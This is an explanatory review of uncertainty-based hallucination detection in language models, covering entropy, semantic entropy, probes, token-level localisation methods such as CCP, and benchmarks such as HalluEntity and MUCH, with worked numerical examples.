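# Token-level explanations in uncertainty-based hallucination detection for language models

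## What does an uncertainty-based hallucination detector measure?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The text can be fluent even when it is false or unsupported, and researchers call such content hallucination. Uncertainty-based detection is one way to catch hallucinations without looking anything up. A detector computes a score from numbers the model already produces while answering, or from several answers to the same question. The score should be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Most detectors give only one score per answer. A newer group of methods, of which RePPL (2025) is the clearest example, divides the uncertainty among individual words to explain the score.

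*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. An answer can be factually false, as when a model cites a court case that never existed. It can also lack support in the context the model received. For example, a summary may contain a figure that does not appear in the article, which counts as a hallucination even if the figure is correct. The paper calls this second kind "faithfulness hallucination", which can be confusing because researchers who study explanations use "faithfulness" for a different property.

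### How a model arrives at its probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token is typically three or four characters long, though common sequences get their own token (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to 1. A decoding procedure then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. The model adds the chosen token to the text and computes new probabilities for the next one, until the answer ends. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything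 before it.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, November 2026), a survey, describes how the model computes those probabilities. For every token position, the model keeps a long vector of numbers called the hidden state, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Each of these components adds its own update to the hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into the probabilities for the next token.

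For the current position, each attention head computes one non-negative weight for each token up to and including that position, and these weights sum to 1. The head then mixes information from these positions in proportion to the weights. If an answer token has a weight of 0.7 on a word in the question, 70 per cent of that head's mixture comes from that word's position. A model has many layers, each with many heads, so one large weight is weak evidence that the answer depended on the word.

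### Scores from token probabilities

The simplest uncertainty score is the probability $p$ of the token that the model produced, usually in the form $-\ln p$, which is 0 for a certain token and grows as the token becomes less likely. Entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If one token has probability 0.98 and two others have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.11 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Three tokens with a third each give 1.10 nats.

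Evidence linking entropy to hallucination predates today's chatbots. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, sorted the verbs in machine-written image captions by the model's entropy when it generated them, and checked by hand whether each verb fitted its picture. For their transformer model, about 3 per cent of the verbs in the lowest-entropy band were hallucinations, compared with 44 per cent in the highest. In a second task, a model wrote sentences from Wikipedia tables. Annotators judged 99 per cent of the least uncertain sentences true to the table, compared with 41 per cent of the most uncertain.

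Xiao and Wang also explained why entropy is only loosely linked to hallucination. Entropy rises when unsuitable tokens gain probability, which makes an error more likely, but it rises just as much when the probability is spread over several suitable tokens. If a model splits its probability between "big" and "large", for example, entropy at that position is high even though either word would be correct.

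To score an entire answer, a detector has to combine its tokens. Multiplying the probabilities penalises long answers, since every further token shrinks the product. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms over the $T$ tokens of the answer:

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t$$

Farquhar and colleagues say that this length correction has had some empirical success but has little theoretical justification. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls the average itself "perplexity", but strictly, perplexity is the exponential of the average, which is how Kang and colleagues use the term. Both versions rank answers in the same order, but a cut-off chosen for one can't be used for the other.

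If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.95, their negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.693 and 0.051, and the average is about 0.28 (a perplexity of 1.33 in the strict sense). An answer whose three tokens each had a probability of 0.753 would get the same score. The score therefore doesn't show that the middle token had a probability of only 0.5, and if that token is a surname or a year, it is the one that matters for whether the answer is correct.

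The problem is worse for longer answers. An answer of twenty tokens, nineteen with probability 0.95 and one with probability 0.5, scores 0.083. It therefore appears safer than an answer in which every token has probability 0.9, which scores 0.105. The experiments of Chen and colleagues are consistent with this. Of the methods they compared, the average did best on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words, but it did poorly on CoQA and SQuAD, where answers are longer.

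### Scores from several answers

"Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three token sequences and one answer. Any score built on token probabilities mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about the phrasing. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, is an attempt to remove the phrasing. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers go into one group if each entails the other in the context of the question, and a second language model makes that judgement.
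3. Compute the entropy over the groups instead of over tokens.

Suppose ten sampled answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}.$$

The result can range from 0, if all ten answers agree, to $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, if all ten differ. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which would be 0.39 here.

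This counting method is the "discrete" variant, and it works even when a company provides only its model's text. The standard version weights each group by the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well.

The grouping step can go wrong. When a Llama 2 model was asked for the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, it gave the full date, 1 October 1998, in some samples and only the year in another. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so the method flagged a correct answer. A more serious failure is that the method can miss a false answer. If ten samples repeat the same false answer, they form a single group and score 0. Farquhar and colleagues exclude this form of confident hallucination from their claims. They aim to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example,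 a model asked about the molecular target of the drug sotorasib gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, in some runs and the incorrect KRAS G12D in others.

EigenScore, from Chen and colleagues, also compares several sampled answers, but it uses one hidden-state vector from each. It measures how widely these vectors spread by averaging the logarithms of the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix.

### Probes trained on internal states

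A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal states whether an answer is wrong. To build one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record a hidden state $h$ for each question, mark each of the model's answers right or wrong, and train the classifier to predict these marks from the hidden states. The simplest probe computes $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$. It multiplies each entry of $h$ by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and maps the total to a number between 0 and 1.

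Once trained, a probe needs only one run of the model, while semantic entropy needs perhaps ten. But it requires labelled data and access to the model's internals, which commercial providers seldom grant. The labels don't have to record whether answers are correct. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), as described by Kang and colleagues, trains the classifier to predict whether semantic entropy would be high, so nobody has to mark the answers.

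### From a score to a flag

The detector flags a question when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. The question in the example above scores 0.90 nats, so a threshold of 0.8 would flag it and a threshold of 1.0 would not. Lowering the threshold catches more hallucinations but also flags more correct answers. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, so a hospital and a quiz app will choose different thresholds.

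Researchers usually compare detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one. If two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.3, and three correct ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

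In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.691 for entropy without the grouping by meaning. A value of 0.79 means that in about one in five pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the detector rates the correct one as more uncertain. The trained probe averaged 0.687 in the same tests, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Kang and colleagues instead found that a probe named SAPLMA scored higher than semantic entropy on TriviaQA with a Llama 3 model, at 0.850 against 0.799. Differences in how closely the probes' training data matched the test questions probably explain part of this disagreement.

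AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so a detector can rank answers well even if the answers it scores at 0.8 are wrong far more or less often than 80 per cent of the time. The result also depends on the rule for deciding which answers are correct. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues accepted an answer if its word overlap with a reference answer passed a set level, while other teams ask a language model to judge. Liang and colleagues complain that papers often do not state this rule explicitly and that readers then compare the numbers as if they were alike. Of the 159 papers they counted, 146 tested scores against whether answers were correct and only 11 against whether the given context supported them.

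### Four places to look for uncertainty

The scores described so far use information from different stages of the same computation. Liang and colleagues distinguish four stages, from the inside of the model outwards, and train probes at each stage to predict whether answers are correct. The table gives the probes' AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on two sets of short factual questions.

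| Observation point | What a detector uses there | Examples | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component updates | What each attention head or feed-forward network adds, including attention weights | Attention-based scores | 0.910 | 0.960 |
| Hidden states | The running vector at a token position | EigenScore, most probes | 0.908 | 0.965 |
| Token probabilities | The distribution over the next token | Entropy, average negative log-probability | 0.884 | 0.929 |
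| Meanings | The distribution over groups of equivalent answers | Semantic entropy | 0.871 | 0.922 |

Each stage is derived from the one before it and loses some information. The hidden state is a sum of updates, and the individual updates can't be recovered from the sum alone. Converting the hidden state to probabilities drops its overall scale, and grouping answers by meaning discards their wording. The measured losses are small, though, and nearly zero on multiple-choice questions. The features for each row also included those of every row beneath it, so the differences between rows show how much the deeper information adds to twenty sampled answers, which is a few points at most. Hidden states helped most with errors that the model made at high probability.

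The observation point also affects how easily a score can be traced to particular words, which these AUROC values do not measure. A token probability belongs to one position in the answer, and an attention weight connects two positions. Semantic entropy applies to the question as a whole and has no location in the text, so identifying the words responsible for it takes a further step.

### Attribution, faithfulness and plausibility

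That further step is input attribution, which estimates how much each input token contributed to an output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the result as a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the estimated importance of the $i$-th input token. Some methods delete or mask a token and measure how much the output changes. Others compute gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in a token's vector, and still others use attention weights. To explain uncertainty, a method can use the uncertainty score in place of the output.

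The standard terms for judging such a list come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Sun adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps users achieve their goals.

Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented system to show that highlighting words in the input can help users even when the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with the better-looking highlights, and they make better decisions as a result.

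## What is missing when a detector gives only a score?

A flag tells a user to doubt an answer. Acting on it can require more, and a user may have four different questions:

1. Is the answer wrong?
2. Which words of the answer are wrong?
3. Which part of the input led to the error?
4. What kind of uncertainty does the score reflect?

A single score indicates only whether the answer is likely to be wrong. It doesn't mark the doubtful words (localisation), which would let an editor check one date instead of a whole biography. It also doesn't identify the trigger, a part of the input whose presence makes a particular hallucination more likely. Developers often care more about the trigger because they can rewrite a prompt or remove a document. Finally, the score leaves out the kind of uncertainty, which determines the remedy.

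### Three failures with the same score

Suppose we sample ten answers to each of three questions, and each set of ten splits into groups of 6, 3 and 1, as in the earlier semantic entropy example. All three questions then score 0.90 nats and get the same flag.

| Question | The ten answers | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the first Harry Potter film come out? | 6 give the British release date, 3 the London premiere, 1 the Australian release date | The question has several readings | Ask the user which date they mean |
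| When was the violinist Marta Ellingsen born? | 6 say 1931, 3 say 1928, 1 says 1940 | The model lacks the fact | Look it up, or decline to answer |
| When does this New York yoga studio open? (The system has supplied a page about a London studio.) | 6 say 8:00, as on the London page, 3 say 9:00, 1 says 7:00 | A passage in the context is misleading | Replace the passage |

The film question comes from *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), which points out that the answer depends on details the user left out, such as the country. The yoga question adapts a case from *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The violinist is fictional.

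The remedies don't work when swapped. A user who wants to know when the violinist was born has nothing to clarify, and a search for the film's release date returns several dates, each correct for some reading of the question. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) supports this with an experiment in which clarifying a question reduced the model's uncertainty most when ambiguity was the diagnosed cause and least when the cause was a gap in knowledge.

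Real scores would differ more than they do in this example. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, using 539 questions in three versions: one with a single correct answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer. Vagueness lowered the uncertainty scores, while several acceptable answers raised them. The film question would therefore probably score below the violinist question and might not be flagged.

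Mixing the kinds of uncertainty also made all 16 scores worse at ranking answers. On a scale where random ranking gets 0 and perfect ranking gets 1, semantic entropy got 0.589 on the single-answer questions. It fell to 0.444 when the test also included the vague questions, and to 0.429 on the questions with several acceptable answers.

Liu and colleagues found that asking a model what kind of problem it has works poorly. They gave six models 650 cases and told them to choose between searching for documents, asking the user and reasoning step by step. The best model chose correctly 55 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o 49 per cent. Llama 3 70B managed 41 per cent, little better than the 38 per cent it would have scored by always asking the user. It recognised 97 per cent of the ambiguous questions but only 2 per cent of the cases in which its own lack of ability was the obstacle. All six models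 date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Token-level scores could help with two of the three failures. High uncertainty on the violinist's name would suggest that the model doesn't know her, and high uncertainty on the London page would point to the misleading passage. The film question is harder because its problem is a missing detail, which has no token to highlight.

### Who asks for more than a score

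*RePPL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes existing detectors because they can't explain why a model hallucinates or which part of the input triggers it. It cites research on prompt attacks, in which changes to parts of the input easily produce untrustworthy output. A score computed only from the output doesn't account for the input's role. The paper's opening example supports this argument less well. Llama 3.1 8B names a "Jascha Stoever" as the owner of the company Perplexity and assigns the name high probability, so scores based on token probabilities miss the error. The example shows the need for a better score, which would have warned the user without any explanation.

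In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can debug ordinary software by tracing an error to its source, but have no comparable tools for hallucinations. In one of their examples, a model has to complete a text about a successful singer born in New York whose name starts with "El". Adding the sentence "he never watched the Lion King" makes the model more likely to write "Elton John", who wrote songs for that film but wasn't born in New York. A developer who saw only a high score on "Elton John" would have no reason to suspect the sentence about the film.

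Sun and colleagues are equally critical of ordinary token-level attribution, so their paper supports the need for explanations more than the usual way of producing them. A list of important words for one prompt doesn't show whether the same words would cause the same error in another prompt. Their method therefore looks for word combinations that reproduce the error across many prompts.

*Show Me the Work* (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers about automated tools, and eight brought up the need to explain uncertainty. Several didn't understand how tools arrive at their confidence figures. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" one asked. Another said that a bare percentage would make him more sceptical, and wanted the tool to add a reason, for instance that a report's author had often had papers retracted. But a third, who used tools for spotting AI-generated media, said the confidence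 figure helped.

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) says that numbers are hard to act on because they don't show where the uncertainty comes from. The paper introduces CLUE, a method that describes those sources in words. However, fact-checkers ask for reasons that concern evidence and its reliability, which a highlighted word in a question doesn't provide.

Kirchhof and colleagues make the most general case, arguing that a chatbot should say which answers are competing, why it is uncertain between them and what information would settle the matter. Asked about the film, it could give the British date and mention that other countries had different ones. To show that such ambiguity is common, they cite an earlier finding that 56 per cent of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, are ambiguous. They also require faithfulness,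 meaning that the alternatives must reflect the model's actual internal state rather than a list it picked up from similar examples in its training data. A fluent chatbot could easily fail this requirement without anyone noticing.

### When a score is enough

Many systems compare the score with a threshold, then withhold the answer or pass the case to a person, without ever showing anyone the score. An explanation adds nothing to that comparison, and Kirchhof and colleagues accept that numbers work better when the recipient is another automated system. If the person who receives the case checks the whole answer anyway, highlights can at most save time, and they may draw attention away from the error.

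Liu and colleagues object to withholding answers as a general policy. Declining is right for a question about the weather in 2050, which nobody can answer. When a question is answerable, declining loses a correct answer that a search or a clarifying question might have produced. This is a good objection, but it doesn't show that a system always needs a diagnosis. A developer could run a web search for every flagged question, which would help with the violinist and do little harm elsewhere apart from the cost.

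More trust isn't always better, so the claim that a bare score limits trust also needs care. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) use "calibrated trust" to mean reliance that matches what a system can do. Overtrust means relying on it too much, and undertrust means relying on it too little. They surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT. Among the users, 49 per cent said hallucinations had not changed their trust, and 31 per cent had lost a great deal of it. Some adjusted their trust to the stakes: "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%".

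A score can support this kind of adjustment without an explanation if its values match real error rates. An explanation can undermine calibrated trust if it makes the verdict more convincing but no more accurate. People can also rely on the explanation instead of checking the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 208 people. Participants found written explanations more helpful than a certainty figure alone, but they relied on the AI's verdicts to a similar extent and opened less of the evidence.

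Bad explanations are also harder to catch than bad scores. Anyone with labeled answers can compute a detector's AUROC, but *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, notes that researchers have no standard benchmark for explanations and no agreed correct explanation of why a model hallucinated in a given case. Until someone has tested an explanation, it is safer to show people an accurate score alone.

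### Detectors that write their reasons

Explanations can also come from sources other than uncertainty. HuDEx, by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), is a separate language model with 8 billion parameters that judges whether an answer contains a hallucination and explains why. Two of its three training datasets had labels but no explanations, so the researchers used the larger Llama 3 70B to write them. They kept an explanation only if the accompanying verdict matched the existing label.

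HuDEx classified 80.6 per cent of the test dialogues correctly, compared with 72.5 per cent for GPT-4o. On a collection of real user queries that HuDEx had not been trained on, it scored 72.6 per cent, compared with 78.0 per cent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also graded the explanations for factuality and clarity. On the three collections where HuDEx was compared with Llama 3 70B, its explanations averaged between 4.5 and 4.8 out of 6. Llama's explanations scored lower on two of these collections and higher on the third.

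These grades don't measure faithfulness to the model that wrote the answer. HuDEx reads only text, so its explanations can describe what is wrong with an answer but not what happened inside that model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that when there is no adequate source text, HuDEx falls back on its own knowledge and its explanations may contain hallucinations.

FENCE, introduced by Xie, Zhou and colleagues in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (2024), relies more on outside evidence. To check a full answer, a language model splits it into separate claims. Search tools then collect documents for each claim from Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph. FENCE labels each claim as supported, contradictory or unverified, and writes a critique explaining the label.

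Learning to write critiques made the verdicts slightly more accurate. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims paired with documents, FENCE reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) of 74.7 per cent. A version trained on labels alone reached 71.8 per cent, and adding only the critiques raised this to 73.7. The critiques were also useful without a human reader. Xie and colleagues had a model use them to correct its own answers, then used FENCE's scores to select answers for further training, and the model's output became more factual. The method requires a search and a separate judgement for every claim, and it has little evidence to use when the search finds nothing relevant.

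### Mapping an answer against its source

*Explainable Hallucination through Natural Language Inference Mapping* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents HaluMap, a method that needs no training of its own. HaluMap splits a source document into $M$ segments and an answer into $N$ segments, usually sentences. For each pair, an existing model estimates the probabilities that the source segment entails the answer segment, contradicts it or does neither. A user can view the resulting grid as a heatmap in which unsupported sentences stand out.

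The raw grid is noisy, because the model sometimes reports contradictions between sentences that are perfectly compatible. HaluMap therefore also compares the document with itself, on the assumption that a document rarely contradicts itself, and subtracts the average result for each source segment:

$$\tilde N_{m,n,s} = N_{m,n,s} - \bar N^{\text{self}}_{m,s}$$

Here $m$ is the source segment, $n$ the answer segment and $s$ the relation, such as contradiction. If a source sentence has a contradiction score of 0.60 against a summary sentence but averages 0.55 against the rest of its own document, subtracting that average leaves 0.05. HaluMap scores the whole answer by averaging the highest entailment value for each answer segment.

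On LLM-AggreFact, HaluMap reached a balanced accuracy of 69.6 per cent, about five points below FENCE. HaluMap shows which sentences lack support, and anyone can check the result by reading the source. But it needs a source to compare with, so it can't assess an answer to a trivia question that comes without one, and it will accept a false statement that the source also makes. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with length. Checking a 10-sentence summary against a 100-sentence document takes 1,000 comparisons, plus about 10,000 to compare the document with itself.

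### What uncertainty offers instead

An uncertainty-based explanation needs no reference text and no second model trained to judge answers. It uses signals from the model that produced the answer, so it can at least in principle show what that model depended on. It can assign scores to the question as well as the answer, which neither HuDEx's written verdict nor HaluMap's grid does. Huang and colleagues use attention weights partly because these require little computation. They argue that deletion and gradient methods require too much for real-time detection.

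RePPL requires ten sampled answers and, like a probe, access to the model's internals. It can mark a birth year as doubtful but, unlike FENCE, can't supply the correct year or cite a document. The best signal may depend on the type of error. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) report that semantic entropy works for claims that the source can't confirm but generally fails on claims that contradict it. Attention over the input tokens worked better for contradictions.

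An uncertainty-based detector can miss hallucinations that the model generates confidently. The explanation doesn't help in these cases either, because without a flag the user has no reason to look at the highlights.

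## Can token probabilities show which words of an answer are wrong?

The simplest way to explain an uncertainty score is to mark the doubtful tokens in the answer. Every token already comes with a probability, so the cheapest form of localisation just colours the improbable ones. (RePPL also scores answer tokens, through its OuterPPL component, which the next section explains.)

However, raw probability is a poor guide to errors. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a short biography of Madonna in which a model got the number of Grammy Awards wrong. Highlighting by probability marked a correct statement instead.

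### Why a correct word can be improbable

Suppose a model is writing a biography and has reached the words "She was born in". It assigns 0.4 to "1947", 0.3 to "London" and 0.2 to "1948", and spreads the last 0.1 over many other tokens. It then writes "1947". The probability of "1947" looks low partly because 0.3 went to "London", which doesn't contradict it. The model could give the place first and the year afterwards, and both could be correct. Of the other two leading candidates, only "1948" conflicts with "1947".

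Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that can lower a word's probability:

- uncertainty about what to say next, such as whether to give a year or a place
- uncertainty about wording, such as "doctor" or "physician"
- uncertainty about the fact, such as 1947 or 1948

A model may be uncertain about a fact, how to word it, or what to say next. Only uncertainty about the fact suggests an error, but token probability and entropy combine all three. Semantic entropy reduces the effect of wording, but uncertainty about what to say next still affects it.

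### Claim-Conditioned Probability

Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP), the method of Fadeeva and colleagues, tries to measure only the uncertainty about the fact. It relies on a natural language inference (NLI) model, the kind of entailment model that HaluMap uses. For each word of the answer, CCP works as follows:

1. Take the ten most probable words at that position, including the one the model chose.
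2. Put each alternative in place of the chosen word, and let the NLI model compare the new text with the original.
3. If the new text entails the original, count the alternative as another way of saying the same thing.
4. If it contradicts the original, count the alternative as a rival answer to the same question.
5. If it does neither, the alternative is neutral. Treat it as a different kind of claim and ignore it.

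The score is the probability of the entailing words divided by the probability of the entailing and contradicting words together:

$$\mathrm{CCP}(x_j)=\frac{\sum_{k\in E}P(x_j^k\mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k\in E\cup C}P(x_j^k\mid x_{<j})}$$

Here $x_j$ is the chosen word, $x_{<j}$ is the text before it, and $x_j^k$ is the $k$-th alternative. $E$ is the set of entailing alternatives, including the chosen word, and $C$ is the set of contradicting alternatives. A high value means the model's uncertainty about the fact was low.

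In the example, "1947" entails itself, "1948" contradicts it and "London" is neutral. The score is therefore 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.67, instead of 0.4. CCP removes doubt about wording in a similar way. If a model continues "Her father was a" with "doctor" at 0.35, "physician" at 0.35 and "lawyer" at 0.1, the CCP of "doctor" is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88.

Function words such as "the" and "of" always get a CCP of 1, so the method never flags them. To score a whole claim, Fadeeva and colleagues multiply the CCPs of its words and subtract the product from 1. If "born" has a CCP of 0.95 and "1947" has 0.67, the claim that she was born in 1947 has an uncertainty of 1 − (0.95 × 0.67), or about 0.36.

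In the full pipeline, a language model first splits the answer into short claims, and the system highlights every claim whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Claims often share words. In "She was born in 1947 in London", for example, "She was born" belongs to both the claim about the year and the claim about the place. If only the claim about the year exceeds the threshold, the system leaves the shared words unmarked and highlights only the year.

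Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of 100 famous people. They used FActScore, a tool that checks claims against Wikipedia, to label each claim as supported or not. For the four models that wrote in English, CCP's AUROC ranged from 0.58 (GPT-3.5) to 0.71 (Jais 13B), far from the 1.0 that would mean perfect separation. CCP beat the best alternative for each model by 0.04 to 0.07.

The researchers also had people label 100 claims from one model, Vicuna 13B. CCP scored 0.78 against these labels, compared with 0.67 for plain probability and 0.72 for FActScore itself. They conclude that uncertainty can be a strong alternative to checking claims against an outside source, but 100 claims, most of them correct, is a small sample to base that on.

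Some of CCP's performance comes from implementation details. Excluding function words raised AUROC by 0.03. Considering five alternatives instead of ten lowered it by 0.02, which may partly explain the weak result for GPT-3.5, whose provider revealed only five. Giving the NLI model the whole preceding sentence, instead of only the claim up to the word in question, lowered AUROC by more than 0.07.

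CCP also depends on the NLI model's classifications. If that model misclassified "1948" as neutral, the score for "1947" would rise from 0.67 to 1, indicating no uncertainty. Like other uncertainty scores, CCP misses confident hallucinations, because a wrong year with a probability of 0.98 leaves almost no probability for the alternatives.

### HalluEntity

To test localisation directly, researchers need texts in which someone has marked the wrong words. For *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025), Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues built such a dataset, HalluEntity, from 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. The FActScore dataset already contained a list of short, labelled facts for each biography. For the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the list has a true fact about the date and a false one about the place. GPT-4o used these lists to divide each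 biography into small units of meaning and label each unit, so that "March 9, 1941" counts as correct and "Ramos Mejia" as hallucinated. The researchers then checked and corrected the labels by hand.

The result is 18,785 labelled units, averaging 1.63 words each, of which about 15 per cent are hallucinated. Yeh and colleagues call all of the units entities, although they include words such as "he" and "on", which always count as correct.

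They then ran 17 open models over the biographies and computed five scores from each model's probabilities. Besides negative log-probability, entropy and CCP, they tested two scores that make more use of context:

- SAR multiplies a token's negative log-probability by a measure of how much the sentence's meaning changes when the token is removed.
- Focus scores only keywords, such as names and nouns. It adds together a token's negative log-probability and entropy, after adjusting the probabilities for how common each word is. It then adds part of the uncertainty of earlier tokens, in proportion to the attention that the current token pays to them.

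The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Precision is the share of flagged entities that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong entities that the score flags. Both depend on the threshold, and Yeh and colleagues chose the one with the best F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
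| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

If 150 of 1,000 entities were wrong, negative log-probability would catch 111 of the errors but also flag about 506 correct entities. Focus would catch 99 errors and flag about 160 correct entities. CCP had a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 1, which is no better than flagging every entity in this dataset.

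The choice of model mattered less than the choice of score. Across all 17 models, negative log-probability's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.62 and Focus's from 0.74 to 0.79. Larger models were rarely much better than smaller ones from the same family. All five scores did poorly on biographies with few errors, where readers most need help finding the mistake. When fewer than 10 per cent of the entities were wrong, the best F1 was around 0.2.

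### Why these scores flag too much

Names and numbers have low probabilities even when they are correct, because many alternatives could fit the same position. They are also wrong more often than other words, so flagging them catches errors but also marks many correct ones. Focus scores only keywords, so it ignores words like "is" and "to", but in one biography it highlighted "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale", both of them correct. Part of its advantage therefore comes from selecting the kinds of words that tend to be wrong, rather than from measuring uncertainty better.

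Detectors also wrongly flag common names, correctly used technical terms and names that span several tokens. An accurate phrase that is rare in the training data is improbable wherever it occurs. A detector that averages token scores over a name also loses the surrounding context that supports the name.

A word's position in the sentence also distorts the scores. In HalluEntity, the hallucination rate was 9 per cent for the first six words of a sentence and 36 per cent for the last six. Yet negative log-probability tended to raise false alarms at the start, where a sentence can go in many directions, and to miss errors near the end, where the earlier words have narrowed the options.

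Focus corrects for this by passing uncertainty from earlier words to later ones. In a biography of the footballer Fernandinho, it linked the later words "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005" to the earlier hallucinated phrase "Ukrainian club" and marked them as doubtful, although they looked fairly safe by probability alone. This can also make correct words look doubtful merely because they follow a doubtful one.

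SAR has the opposite weakness and misses many names. It measures little change in meaning when either "Santa" or "Cruz" is removed from a sentence about Santa Cruz, so it gives both tokens little weight.

HalluEntity probably makes token probabilities look worse than they are, though. ChatGPT generated the biographies, but the probabilities came from other models, such as Llama. A low probability may only mean that Llama would have generated different wording. Fadeeva and colleagues had criticised this kind of test a year earlier, so they used biographies that each model had generated itself. The highlights in HalluEntity can at best locate errors, not explain ChatGPT's uncertainty, because none of the scores used ChatGPT's probabilities.

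### Tests on the model's own answers

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem. The researchers took questions in English, French, German and Spanish from Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark in which people marked the hallucinated spans of model answers. Four small open models answered the questions, and the researchers stored the probabilities of the 24 most likely tokens at every step. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 judged the answers using Wikipedia. MUCH includes only the answers on which the two agreed about every claim, a total of 4,873 answers with 20,751 claims.

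The scores were much better on MUCH. CCP reached an AUROC of 0.772, SAR 0.746, entropy 0.737 and the plain probability of the chosen token 0.732. On HalluEntity, plain probability reached only 0.57 for Llama 3 8B. Using the answering model's own probabilities probably explains some of the gain. The tests also differ in that MUCH ignores function words when it scores a claim and excludes answers on which the two judges disagreed, which removed many ambiguous cases.

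Even so, CCP's advantage over plain probability was only 0.04, and its flags were not reliable enough for routine use. With a threshold strict enough for 80 per cent of the flags to be right, CCP caught only 23.5 per cent of the false claims. It also took 124 per cent as long as writing the answers, because the NLI model has to compare many alternatives, while plain probability added 0.3 per cent in MUCH. Fadeeva and colleagues measured an overhead of only 8 per cent for CCP in their setup.

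A follow-up paper, *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse et al., 2026), replaces the NLI model with word statistics from Wikipedia. Tokens such as "699" and "499" tend to appear next to the same tokens, which suggests that one could replace the other, so the method (KTC) treats them as contradicting. It doesn't treat "an" and "the" as contradicting, because they have different neighbours. KTC's score is high only if the language model spreads its probability over several candidates and those candidates contradict one another.

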